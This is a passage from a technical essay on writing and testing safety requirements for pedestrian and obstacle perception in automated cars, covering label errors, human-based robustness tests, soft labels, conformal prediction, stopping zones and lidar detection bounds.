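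If the remaining errors are mostly disagreements between careful people, cleaning the labels further won't help, and a different kind of requirement is needed. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst suggest having several people label part of the data and, where annotators disagree, judging a system's output less rigidly as right or wrong. Other options are to define the requirement by what people can see, to make it independent of the object's class, or to take the reference data from instruments.

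### Why human labels cannot verify rare failures

A 7% limit leaves some room for label errors, but a safety target for a driverless car may be thousands of times stricter. Suppose the owner wants the system to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. A test with 100,000 pedestrians then allows ten misses. If 0.1% of the labels are spurious and the system correctly ignores them, the test counts 100 misses that never happened.

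A team can review those 100 by hand and remove them, but this corrects only the label errors that count against the system. Suppose the labels also omit 1% of real pedestrians, a smaller share than in any of the relabelled datasets. If the system misses 5% of these 1,000 people, it has missed 50, which is five times the allowance. The review brings the measured miss rate close to zero, but that rate doesn't include these 50 misses.

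Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because reviewers tend to overlook the same people. Even if each overlooked 5% of people independently of the others, two together would overlook 25 in 10,000, and three would overlook a little over one in 10,000, which is about the target. Contested cases alone can also decide the result at this level. With an allowance of ten misses, a dozen figures that half the annotators call people are enough to turn a pass into a failure.

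Small test sets also limit how low a miss rate can be shown, for purely statistical reasons. When a system misses none of *n* independent pedestrians, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. The KITTI images on which Penquitt and colleagues tested their correction method had 896 labelled pedestrians, so missing none of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.33%. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent pedestrians with no misses. The number of boxes can overstate the evidence because the same person can be labelled in several images. Caltech's training images contain 13,674 person labels but only 1,273 different people.

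Larger datasets can remove the statistical limit on an accuracy figure, but not the limit imposed by the labels. Hasan and colleagues count 201,323 different people in the daytime images of EuroCity Persons. If these people were independent samples with perfect labels, a detector that missed none of them would support a miss rate below about one in 67,000. That rate allows about three misses among the 201,323 people, so four wrong labels would cause more apparent misses than the target allows.

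## Stating a requirement in terms of what people see

Where careful people still disagree about labels, the owner can write human judgement into the requirement. The requirement could be that the system keeps working in all conditions where people can still recognise the object, or that its confidence in each class matches the share of annotators who choose that class.

### Reliable wherever people are

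Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the idea that frost or noise can make a car in a photograph harder to see without changing what people take it for. As long as people still recognise the car, a vision system should too. Czarnecki is also among the researchers. He and Salay had argued that labelled examples cannot replace a specification, and this method supplies part of one, because it covers a whole range of images. It has four steps:

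1. Choose image changes that could cause a hazard. The researchers took a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision, kept the 954 that apply to single images, and selected eight changes that software can apply at any strength: frost, brightness, contrast, poor focus, noise, compression and two kinds of colour change.

2. Measure how much a change degrades an image. The software's own settings are no use for this, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark image and ruin a bright one. The researchers define a "visual change" from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus the image's Visual Information Fidelity, an existing measure of how well an altered image preserves the information in the original.

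3. Find the point at which people start to fail. About 2,000 people on a crowdsourcing platform each saw images for 200 milliseconds, with a noise pattern between images, and chose "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 original images and each altered version, and nobody saw two versions of the same image. The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the value at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. For frost, it was 0.84.

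4. Test the system within that range. Software adds frost to other images at random strengths, up to a visual change of 0.84. The system's accuracy on these images must be at least as high as on the originals.

Another version of the requirement compares the system's answers with each other, so it needs no reference labels. When frost is added, the system must keep its original answer as often across the whole tolerated range as it does for images that have hardly changed. This is useful when annotators disagree about the class. If a system classifies a person wheeling a bicycle as a pedestrian in a clear image, it should not switch to "rider" because of some frost, and testers can check this without deciding which class is right.

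### What the human experiments can support

The range of visual change that people tolerate depends on the images. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and on the very small pictures of CIFAR-10. The table shows the largest visual change at which people's accuracy held up and the largest at which their answers stayed consistent.

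| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The owner of a pedestrian requirement would therefore need a new experiment with images from the vehicle's own cameras. The researchers expect the result to apply to other road images from the same area with the same resolution and quality. They recalculated the ranges from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no real difference, but this is a weak test because the subsets overlapped with each other and with the full set. Some of the ranges also seem unstable, since in the contrast results consistency dropped long before accuracy on one dataset and long after it on the other.

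The size of the experiment also affects the requirement. Suppose people recognise 95% of the original images. With 100 answers at a given level of frost, a drop becomes statistically significant only when accuracy falls to 90%, whereas with 1,000 answers a fall to about 94% is enough. A small experiment therefore detects the drop only at heavier frost and sets a wider range, which makes the requirement stricter just because fewer answers were collected.

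### Why all thirteen models failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were all below one percentage point on ImageNet but reached ten points on CIFAR-10.

The check itself explains some of these failures. ResNet50, a widely used model, recognised 99.5% of the original ImageNet images and 99.1% of those with noise. The difference was 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. For 95% confidence, the check adds 1.645 standard deviations to the difference and requires a total of zero or less, but ResNet50's total was about 1.5 points. A model that did equally well on both kinds of image would also fail, because the added term is always positive. With this much uncertainty, ResNet50 would need to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put it above 100%. An owner who uses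 this check should allow a small margin, such as half a point, and test enough images to measure a difference that small.

The consistency check found a weakness that the accuracy scores had not shown. On compressed CIFAR-10 images, one model ranked second of seven models in accuracy, both on an existing benchmark and in the new test. It kept 99.9% of its answers when the compression was barely visible, but only 93.7% over the whole range of compression that people tolerate, the lowest of the seven.

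People determine only the range of the test, and the required accuracy is the model's own accuracy on unaltered images. In one illustration, ResNet50 recognised one of three photographs and a third of the altered versions, so it met the accuracy requirement. A pedestrian detector that misses half the people in clear images could also pass, so the requirement has to be paired with an absolute figure such as 93%. The eight changes also don't include distance or objects blocking the view, which cause much of the doubt about pedestrians. The experiment tested the recognition of cars in photographs, not the detection of people in traffic.

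### Scoring a detector against the spread of answers

The alternative is to use the annotators' disagreement as the target. Penquitt and colleagues propose a score called Average Similarity for comparing detectors with the soft labels from their relabelling. Each detection needs a share for every class and one for "background", meaning that there is no object. The calculation has four steps:

1. Match detections to reference objects by IoU, as for AP.
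2. Calculate the similarity, which is 1 minus the distance between the detection's shares and the soft label. A detection that matches nothing is compared with 100% background.
3. Sort the detections from the most to the least decided, using entropy, a measure of how widely the shares are spread.
4. Go down the list and record the recall and the average similarity so far. The score is the area under the resulting curve, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

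Suppose the reference list contains three people: a walker, the person wheeling the bicycle and the person behind the van. The system misses the person behind the van and reports the poster as a person.

| Detection | System's shares | Reference | Similarity | Average so far | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.98 pedestrian, 0.02 background | 1.00 pedestrian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Person with bicycle | 0.95 pedestrian, 0.05 rider | 0.73 pedestrian, 0.27 rider | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
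| Poster | 0.60 pedestrian, 0.40 background | background | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The area is a third of 0.98 plus a third of 0.88, or 0.62. If the system had given the person with the bicycle exactly the annotators' shares, the area would be 0.66. AP, calculated as a full area, is 0.67 in both cases because it uses confidence only to rank the detections, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

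AP has the same blind spot on real detectors. The table shows AP against the new labels and the average distance for detections that matched an object. A distance of 36% means that about a third of the probability was on the wrong class or on background.

| Detector | Cityscapes AP | Cityscapes Average Similarity | Cityscapes distance | KITTI AP | KITTI Average Similarity | KITTI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
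| Grounding DINO | 43.8 | 54.9 | 36% | 39.4 | 60.5 | 40% |
| RT-DETR | 42.5 | 53.0 | 33% | 27.3 | 40.5 | 28% |
| YOLOv8 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 20% | 26.7 | 28.5 | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41.0 | 12.7 | 59% | 26.7 | 32.8 | 35% |

On Cityscapes, the four detectors are within four AP points of each other, but their Average Similarity ranges from 13 to 55. Across all datasets and detectors, Average Similarity rises with AP (correlation 0.78) and, unlike AP, falls as the distance grows (correlation −0.58).

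Penquitt and colleagues made a rough human comparison using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. The answers annotators gave with and without a proposed class were about 0.1 apart. On COCO, the detectors' matched detections were between 0.26 and 0.63 from the annotators' answers.

The exception is YOLOv8 on KITTI, at 0.09. Its answers were about as close to the annotators' as the annotators' two sets of answers were to each other, but it had the lowest Average Similarity of the six detectors tested on that dataset. It was trained on KITTI's old labels and probably found mainly the clear objects, on which annotators agree anyway. An owner who looks only at the distance for matched detections would reward a system for missing people who are hard to label.

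Part of the measured gap comes from how the researchers had to process the detectors' output. Most detectors give a separate confidence for each class but none for background. The researchers adjusted these confidences to reflect how often detections were correct, and derived a background share from them. Whether a detection was correct depended partly on whether its box was in the right place, so doubt about a box's position can appear as doubt about whether there is an object.

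Soft labels also vary by chance. If 70% of all annotators would call a figure a pedestrian, the share among 11 of them will differ from 0.70 by about 0.11 on average. Even a system that gave the true 0.70 would therefore reach an average similarity of only about 0.89 on such figures, so a requirement should not demand a near-perfect score.

Training on soft labels has helped a little. It reduced RT-DETR's calibration error on COCO (the average gap between its confidence and how often it is right) from 3.0% to 2.4%, but the results for YOLOv8 were mixed. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the gains were small because the training methods were designed for single labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft-label training in general, on the grounds that the spread of answers estimates the true probabilities better than any single vote.

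### A set of classes with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or rider", with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It works with any classifier. Suppose the owner wants a 90% guarantee and has 99 labelled objects that the classifier did not learn from:

1. For each object, note the share that the classifier gave to the correct class.
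2. Sort the 99 values and take the tenth smallest, say 0.22.
3. For a new object, return every class with a share of at least 0.22.

If the classifier gives a new object 0.60 for pedestrian, 0.30 for rider and 0.10 for other, the set is "pedestrian or rider". The guarantee holds because the new object's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted values, and the set leaves out the correct class only if that value lands in one of the lowest ten places. This requires the new objects to be of the same kind as the 99 labelled objects. If the labelled objects come from daytime recordings, the guarantee does not cover objects recorded at night.

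The 90% is also an average over all objects, so, like a detection rate, it can hold even if the sets are wrong for every wheelchair user.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) examines what "the right class" means when annotators disagree. The usual method takes a majority vote, so the conformal guarantee covers only the voted label. For example, a set of recordings might show 1,000 people next to bicycles at dusk. For 500 of them, all annotators agree and the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.95. For the other 500, 60% of annotators answer "pedestrian" and 40% "rider", and the classifier gives these classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

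With voted labels, the 500 contested people all count as pedestrians, with a value of 0.60. The hundredth smallest of the 1,000 values is then 0.60, so the set for each contested person is "pedestrian" alone. Every set contains the voted label. But a randomly chosen annotator's answer is in the set for all of the clear people and only 60% of the contested ones, or 80% overall, below the promised 90%.

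The remedy is to draw each object's label at random, in proportion to the annotators' answers. About 200 of the contested people then get the label "rider", with a value of 0.40. The hundredth smallest value falls to 0.40, and the set for each contested person becomes "pedestrian or rider", which contains every annotator's answer.

Stutz and colleagues call this Monte Carlo conformal prediction. One draw per object preserves the full guarantee, but the result depends on chance. Several draws per object make the result more stable, but repeating objects breaks an assumption of the proof, and the guaranteed rate drops from 90% to 80%. In their experiments with artificial data, the actual rate stayed close to the target. They also give a version that restores almost all of the guarantee by setting aside some labelled objects for a correction.

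They tested the method on photographs of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree and confirming the condition can take invasive tests. Sets calibrated on voted labels to reach a rate of 72% fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own answers. The random draws closed this gap. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) later showed that e-values, a different measure of statistical evidence, allow several draws per object without weakening the guarantee. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) uses the method to classify galaxies.

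For a perception system, the owner could require that the set of classes the system returns include a randomly chosen annotator's answer for at least 95% of detected people, and that the set contain no more than 1.3 classes on average. Without the size limit, a system could pass by always returning every class. Testers can calculate the rate directly from soft labels. If 73% of annotators label a person a pedestrian and the rest label them a rider, the set "pedestrian" scores 0.73 for that person and "pedestrian or rider" scores 1.

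This guarantee covers what annotators would answer, which may differ from what was on the road. If they all mistake a distant poster for a man, a set without "pedestrian" counts as wrong. The method as described here also needs an object to classify, so it produces no set for a person the system never detects. The requirement therefore can't replace a limit on missed pedestrians.

### Is human judgement a good enough standard?

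Drivers often fail to see pedestrians at night, and a requirement based on human performance does not apply in conditions where people begin to fail. In Tempe, a requirement based on what people recognise in the forward camera's images would not have required the system to detect Elaine Herzberg during the seconds when only the radar and lidar had detected her. It might even have excluded things a person at the site could see, because the NTSB's investigators could see much better there than the video suggested.

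Hu and colleagues present human performance as the minimum to expect of a system that takes over a human task. The objection is much weaker when human performance is only a minimum, but the owner also needs a requirement based on the vehicle. A car that takes four seconds to stop gently has to detect people four seconds ahead, whether or not a driver could see them.

Unlike drivers, annotators can study a still frame for as long as they like. This is why the participants in the 2022 experiment saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. That limit made their task harder than a driver's, because a driver can watch a doubtful figure for several seconds as it moves. But the participants also knew that they were looking for cars, and the researchers drew on equal numbers of pictures with and without them. This made the task easier than a driver's, since a driver on an empty road at night may not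 expect anyone. It is unclear which effect is larger. The owner can choose a longer viewing time, but people would then probably tolerate more frost or noise, so the system would have to as well.

The difference in evidence is a bigger problem for soft labels. Suppose 11 annotators see one dark frame, and six of them call a figure a pedestrian. A system with lidar and the previous two seconds of data may correctly classify the figure as a pedestrian with full confidence. Average Similarity would give it only about 0.55, and a system that reproduced the annotators' split would score higher. Soft labels are therefore a suitable target only when annotators have seen the same evidence as the system, or when they still disagree after looking more carefully and at more frames.

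Shares of 0.73 pedestrian and 0.27 rider don't determine how a vehicle should act, but they are useful if the planning software takes every class in the set into account. The car can then prepare both for a person on foot and for one who rides off. Software that acts only on the most likely class would gain nothing from more accurate shares. A system that is 95% sure of "pedestrian" where annotators are divided would hide the possibility that the person rides off.

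Even then, the score doesn't reflect how dangerous each mistake is. Moving 0.2 from "pedestrian" to "rider" lowers similarity as much as moving 0.2 from "pedestrian" to "background", although the second mistake may lead the car to ignore somebody in its path. The owner can limit that mistake separately, for example by requiring that the share for "background" never exceed the annotators' share by more than 0.05 for anyone close to the car's path.

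## Requirements that do not depend on the object's class

A car that detects a person in its lane has to stop, whether annotators label that person a pedestrian, a rider or "other". A class-agnostic requirement therefore covers only whether something solid is there, whether it could enter the car's path, and when. Two annotators who disagree about the class of a person wheeling a bicycle would agree on all three.

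Czarnecki and Salay similarly recommend starting with safety requirements that state which facts the system must perceive in which driving situation. They point out that a slightly rough road matters only for comfort, while a large pothole matters for safety.

### From "classify pedestrians" to a stopping zone

Take the requirement "classify pedestrians correctly" for a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The car has to know about a stationary object in its lane by the time it reaches its stopping distance:

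d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time from the first sensor reading to the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. With t = 0.5 s and firm braking at 3.5 m/s², the distance is 6.9 + 27.6 = 34.5 m. At 70 km/h it is 64 m.

People also step into the car's path from the side. The table shows how long the braking car takes to reach each point and how far a person beside the road could move in that time.

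| Distance ahead | Car arrives after | Reach of a walker at 2 m/s | Reach of a cyclist at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 1.5 m | 5.1 m |
| 20 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 m | 11.1 m |
| 30 m | 2.9 s | 5.7 m | 20.1 m |
| 34.5 m | 4.5 s | 8.9 m | 31.3 m |

For walkers, the stopping zone is the strip the car will drive over plus the distance a walker could cover on either side before the car arrives, so it widens with distance from the car. An oncoming cyclist needs a longer zone, because the cyclist covers another 31 m while the car is stopping.

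The requirement also needs a minimum height. A minimum of 20 cm should still include most people lying on the road, and it excludes leaves and flat cardboard. The new requirement could read: "At up to 50 km/h, the system shall report every solid object at least 20 cm high in the stopping zone, in time for the car to start braking within 0.5 s, and shall place its nearest point no more than 50 cm beyond the true position." The stopping zone has to be 50 cm longer to allow for that position error.

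Using an object's nearest point avoids some disagreements about boxes. Annotators find a vehicle's length hard to judge from behind, but the sensors can see its near end, which is the part the automated car would hit. If a van hides all of a pedestrian except the legs, a box around the legs and a box around the whole body overlap too little to match, but both are about the same distance away. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a matching rule of this kind, which rejects a detection if its nearest surface is too far beyond the object's real one. *Safe Perception* (2022) goes further and describes a monitor that must detect at least the closest object in every lane within the relevant zone, without measuring its size or drawing an accurate box.

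Testers still need a reference list of every solid object in the zone. Existing labels may not be enough. For example, the nuScenes detection score ignores animals, even though a car should avoid hitting a deer.

### Zones outside which a missed object is harmless

SMIRK's requirements already cover only pedestrians on or close to the road. *The missing link* (2021) argues more generally that a safety case should count only hazardous errors, such as missed objects within 20 m. But a fixed distance suits only some speeds. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, a car can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at about 37 km/h or less.

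Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, calculate a zone that also depends on the other vehicle's speed and direction. They call a zone complete if it contains every object that could be dangerous, and sound if it contains nothing else. Completeness is essential. A zone that is unsound merely makes the requirement stricter than necessary. Their method has four steps:

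1. Describe the car and the other vehicle by five numbers: the other vehicle's position relative to the car (two numbers), its relative heading, and both speeds.
2. Mark every combination in which the vehicles overlap.
3. Work backwards in time on a grid, adding every combination from which some steering or acceleration by the two vehicles could lead to an overlap before the car has stopped.
4. Store the result and look up each object's combination in it.

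The grid has 7.2 million points. Topan and colleagues computed it once in 228 seconds, and each lookup then took 4.5 milliseconds.

They used the zone to judge phantom objects, which are objects a system reports when nothing is there. Their requirement forbids phantom vehicles that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. On nuScenes recordings, a detector reported 4,644 phantom vehicles. A circle with roughly the car's stopping distance as its radius contained 305 of them, and the calculated zone contained 35. The calculated zone included at least one phantom outside the circle, a stationary vehicle pointing towards the car.

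Only one in 133 phantoms mattered by this measure, so a score that counts them all equally is a weak measure of safety. But the figures cover only vehicles and one detector. Topan and colleagues also leave out objects hidden behind others, which they expect a separate free-space signal to handle. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a follow-up, acknowledges that the zones are typically larger than necessary and proposes dividing them by manoeuvre.

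Even inside the zone, one missed frame rarely causes a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses spread over a minute might have no effect. The owner should therefore limit the number of consecutive misses as well as the overall rate.

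### Scoring an error by how it changes the planned path

A zone sorts errors into harmful and harmless. A planner-based metric grades them by how much they would change the car's driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so. Its input is a map and the outlines of nearby objects during the last two seconds. They run it once with the reference boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and compare the two predictions:

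PKL = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

P is the probability of each future position given the reference boxes, Q is the probability given the detector's boxes, and the sum covers all positions and moments. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose, as a much simplified example, that the planner gives a 90% probability of driving on and 10% of stopping. A phantom object in the lane changes these to 20% and 80%, and the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. A phantom on the pavement changes them only to 88% and 12%, and the score is 0.002. Average precision would penalise both phantoms equally if they had the same confidence.

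Philion and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of faulty detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. They used 75 scenes on which their planner-based metric and the standard nuScenes score disagreed. The workers agreed with the planner-based metric in 79% of 730 answers. Some of their comments suggest that not all of them understood the task, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the overall preference.

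The metric is class-agnostic because the planner receives outlines without classes. If a detector labels a person with a bicycle as a rider but draws the right box, the score does not change. However, the score depends on how the planner behaves. If the planner does not respond to people at the roadside, missing them does not affect the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises checking the planner thoroughly first and comparing scores only when they come from the same planner.

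Scores based on geometry avoid dependence on the object's class. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether its near side is no farther away than the object's. Averaged with the standard nuScenes score, this measure had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate in simulated driving, compared with 0.699 for mAP. Liao, Cheng and colleagues then trained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path directly from sensor data, with more emphasis on the near parts of objects, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. The combined score still depends on class, since both halves are averages over object classes, but the results support measuring the near side instead of the overlap.

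Other researchers combine many factors into one score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection and cautions that its score can't guarantee a vehicle's safety. Topan and colleagues argue more broadly that such scores can show which of two systems is better but not whether either is good enough. An owner can use them to compare suppliers, but the pass mark should come from a physical quantity such as stopping distance.

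### What unnecessary braking costs

A requirement to report every solid object encourages developers to report too much. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag. Another car follows one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then also brakes at 7 m/s². The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the first car had braked at only 3.5 m/s², the second would have come no closer than about 6 m. Topan and colleagues limit braking caused by phantoms for this reason.

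*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) expresses each error as braking effort. For a phantom, the metric is the average deceleration needed to avoid hitting it, calculated over all frames and multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. For a missed object, it is the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required more than gentle braking, but the total came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

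The table shows the total of these costs for cars in the nuScenes validation recordings. A track here is one phantom or missed car followed over time.

| System | Phantom tracks | Total speed cost (m/s) | Missed tracks | Total of peak braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

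AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom objects than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and had worse consequences. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, produced less than a tenth as many phantoms as AB3DMOT but missed 19% more cars. An owner who limits only one kind of error may get a system that does worse on the other.

Across two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the levels that Kaul and colleagues consider critical. The totals measure braking demand rather than speed actually lost, since the worst single phantom scored 200 m/s, more than any car could lose. The test for possible collisions does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the path of the car that missed them, typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding failures worth examining, not for certifying safety.

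### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one contains something, without identifying what it is. A laser pulse that ends in a cell is evidence that the cell is occupied, and one that passes through is evidence that the cell is free. A cell that no pulse reaches stays unknown.

Suppose a cell starts at even odds, and each pulse that ends there multiplies the odds of "occupied" by 7/3. After three such pulses the odds are about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the odds. This calculation doesn't use a list of classes, so the system can register a fallen ladder even if the training data included none.

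According to *Lane level context and hidden space characterization for autonomous driving* (2021), grids typically represent static objects well, while moving road users carry further information about the space around them. When someone crosses the road, the system has to connect the cells they occupied a moment ago with the ones they occupy now to estimate their speed. Uber's software discarded this kind of history in Tempe. A grid-based requirement should therefore include velocity as well as position for groups of occupied cells.

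### Obstacle detection whose limits engineers can calculate

Human labels can't verify a system that is allowed to miss only one object in 10,000. For simple lidar methods, engineers can calculate what the system must detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives strict bounds for an existing algorithm that contains no neural network. The algorithm uses the angles between neighbouring laser points to remove those that fit the ground, then groups the rest into obstacles. Engineers can use the bounds to find which lidar would meet a given safety standard. *Perception Simplex* (2022) calls such a calculation a detectability model.

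*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the model to air taxis and gives a simplified rule. The algorithm always detects an obstacle if two consecutive laser points return from it and certain conditions hold, such as the surface being too large to fit between the beams.

The rule connects the 20 cm requirement to the sensor. If the lidar's beams are 0.4° apart vertically, they are 24 cm apart at 34.5 m, so an upright surface has to be 48 cm high to guarantee that two beams hit it. The 70 cm of leg visible behind a van is high enough, but a person lying on the road is not. For a 20 cm object at that distance, the beams have to be at most 0.17° apart. If the owner can't change the lidar, the guarantee for a 20 cm object holds only up to about 14 m, and a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less.

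Testers can check this with a box of known size at a measured distance, and no annotator has to decide what the box is. But the guarantee assumes that enough light returns from the surface, and *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex* describes the original limits as applying to obstacles with flat surfaces, such as a cuboid. A leg is round and perhaps 12 cm wide, so the owner needs a similar calculation for the horizontal spacing of the beams. The bounds also cover only missed objects, so testers need a separate test to measure how often the algorithm reports something that isn't there.

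### Posters, reflections, plastic bags and legs

If a requirement does not depend on the object's class, it does not matter what a poster on a bus shelter shows. The panel is solid and stands beside the road, so a lidar-based system reports a flat, stationary surface. A camera-only system might still infer a body with depth from the picture, in which case the test should record that the system reported an object in the wrong place.

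Reflections are harder, because they can make an object appear where there is none. When a laser pulse bounces off a shop window, hits a walker on the pavement and returns the same way, the sensor calculates the walker's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. The walker then appears inside the shop, as far behind the glass as the real one is in front of it. If the walker steps towards the window, the phantom seems to walk out towards the street. The reference answer is still clear, since nothing solid is at that position, and annotators can work this out if they know where the glass is. A system that detects the glass can disregard a point behind it that mirrors a real object in front, but it shouldn't disregard everything there, because somebody may be about to come out of the door.

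A plastic bag can meet the new requirement because it is a real object, may be more than 20 cm high, and may blow into the lane. The system must therefore report it, but would have to recognize it as a bag for the car to know it can drive on. The owner can require the report and leave the response to a separate requirement, such as the 3.5 m/s² limit on unnecessary braking. The height threshold does not solve the problem, because it excludes flat cardboard but not an inflated bag or a block of foam. It also excludes potholes and open manholes, which are dangerous but have no height.

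The legs of a person behind a van are small, but that person could be in the lane within a second or two. The legs meet the height limit, and the stopping-zone requirement applies to them as it does to a whole person. If the sensors miss them, the grid should at least show the space behind the van as unknown. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats such hidden areas as places where an unseen pedestrian or vehicle may be. A system should therefore never report that space as free, and testers can check this without knowing whether anybody was there.

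### Does prediction need the class?

The main objection to dropping the class is that the car also has to predict where an object will go, which depends partly on its class. While the car stops, a cyclist can travel 31 m and a pedestrian about 9 m, but a lamp post doesn't move. For this reason, Topan and colleagues restrict their calculation to vehicles and say that cyclists and pedestrians need a different model of movement.

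One way to avoid needing an object's class is to assume the worst about every object. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) sets a single maximum speed for all objects and keeps a simulated robot away from everywhere a detected point could reach. The robot stayed safe, but on a street the same rule would make a car slow down for lamp posts and parked bicycles up to 31 m from its path, so the car would hardly move.

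A better reply is to use the class only to relax the requirement. The system starts with the widest reach, narrows it when the object's measured speed allows, and narrows it further when the class is certain enough. A wrong or missing class then makes the car slower than necessary, but doesn't make it overlook anybody. In Tempe, by contrast, the class "other" led the software to assume that Elaine Herzberg was standing still. The system still needs classes, but for harmless and fixed objects instead of people, because it has to be sure that something is a lamp post before ignoring the possibility that it will move. Errors about lamp posts are probably rarer than errors about people with bicycles, and a map can record the posts in advance.

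Some objects also matter because of their meaning. A road-closed sign may stand to one side and leave enough room to pass, but the car still has to stop or turn round. Requirements for signs, signals and emergency vehicles therefore have to specify the object's class.

### Annotators also disagree about what to do

When a requirement leaves out the object's class, some of the disagreement shifts to how the car should respond. In September 2026, Tang, Cui and colleagues published *CoLT-Drive*, a test of driving decisions that shows how much. They used image-editing software to insert 50 kinds of object into 29 driving scenes, mostly 15 to 35 m ahead. Three annotators independently labelled 1,768 of the images, listing every acceptable combination of a speed action (such as keep speed, slow down, yield or stop) and a steering action (such as keep lane or move slightly left) for each one.

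The three lists were identical for 78.5% of the images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.825, calculated with a distance that counts overlapping lists as partial agreement. For example, if one annotator accepts only "slow down, keep lane" and another accepts both that and "stop, keep lane", the distance between their lists is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of object | Examples | Lists not identical | Alpha |
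|---|---|---|---|
| Living | pedestrian, dog, e-scooter rider | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Rigid, not living | traffic cone, shopping cart | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazard | pothole, oil spill, broken glass | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockage | fallen tree, overturned forklift | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless | plastic bag, flat cardboard, shadow | 16.3% | 0.771 |
| All | – | 21.5% | 0.825 |

The annotators saw each object's type and position along with the image, but they still disagreed about how strongly to react, whether to stay in the lane or steer around the object, which side was safe, and whether to slow down for something the car could drive over. Even perfect class labels would not have settled these cases.

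The 21.5% disagreement rate reflects a strict criterion, under which one extra acceptable action on one list counts as a disagreement. The rate could still be higher on real roads, because Tang and colleagues chose only scenes in which a person could decide on the right action, and avoided glare, bad weather and dense traffic. Their agreement figures can't be compared directly with those for object classes, because each annotator gives a single answer when labeling a class.

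A list of acceptable actions is still a useful form for a requirement because it allows several right answers. A system passes if its action is on the list. GPT-5.5, the best model Tang and colleagues tested, passed in 83.0% of cases.

The owner then has to decide what belongs on the list when annotators differ. If one annotator's approval is enough, the most lenient person sets the standard. If all three must approve, the system fails for actions that two of them consider safe. Tang and colleagues' annotators instead discussed all 380 disputed images action by action, looking at the object's position, the room available and the surrounding traffic.

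## Acting safely while the class is uncertain

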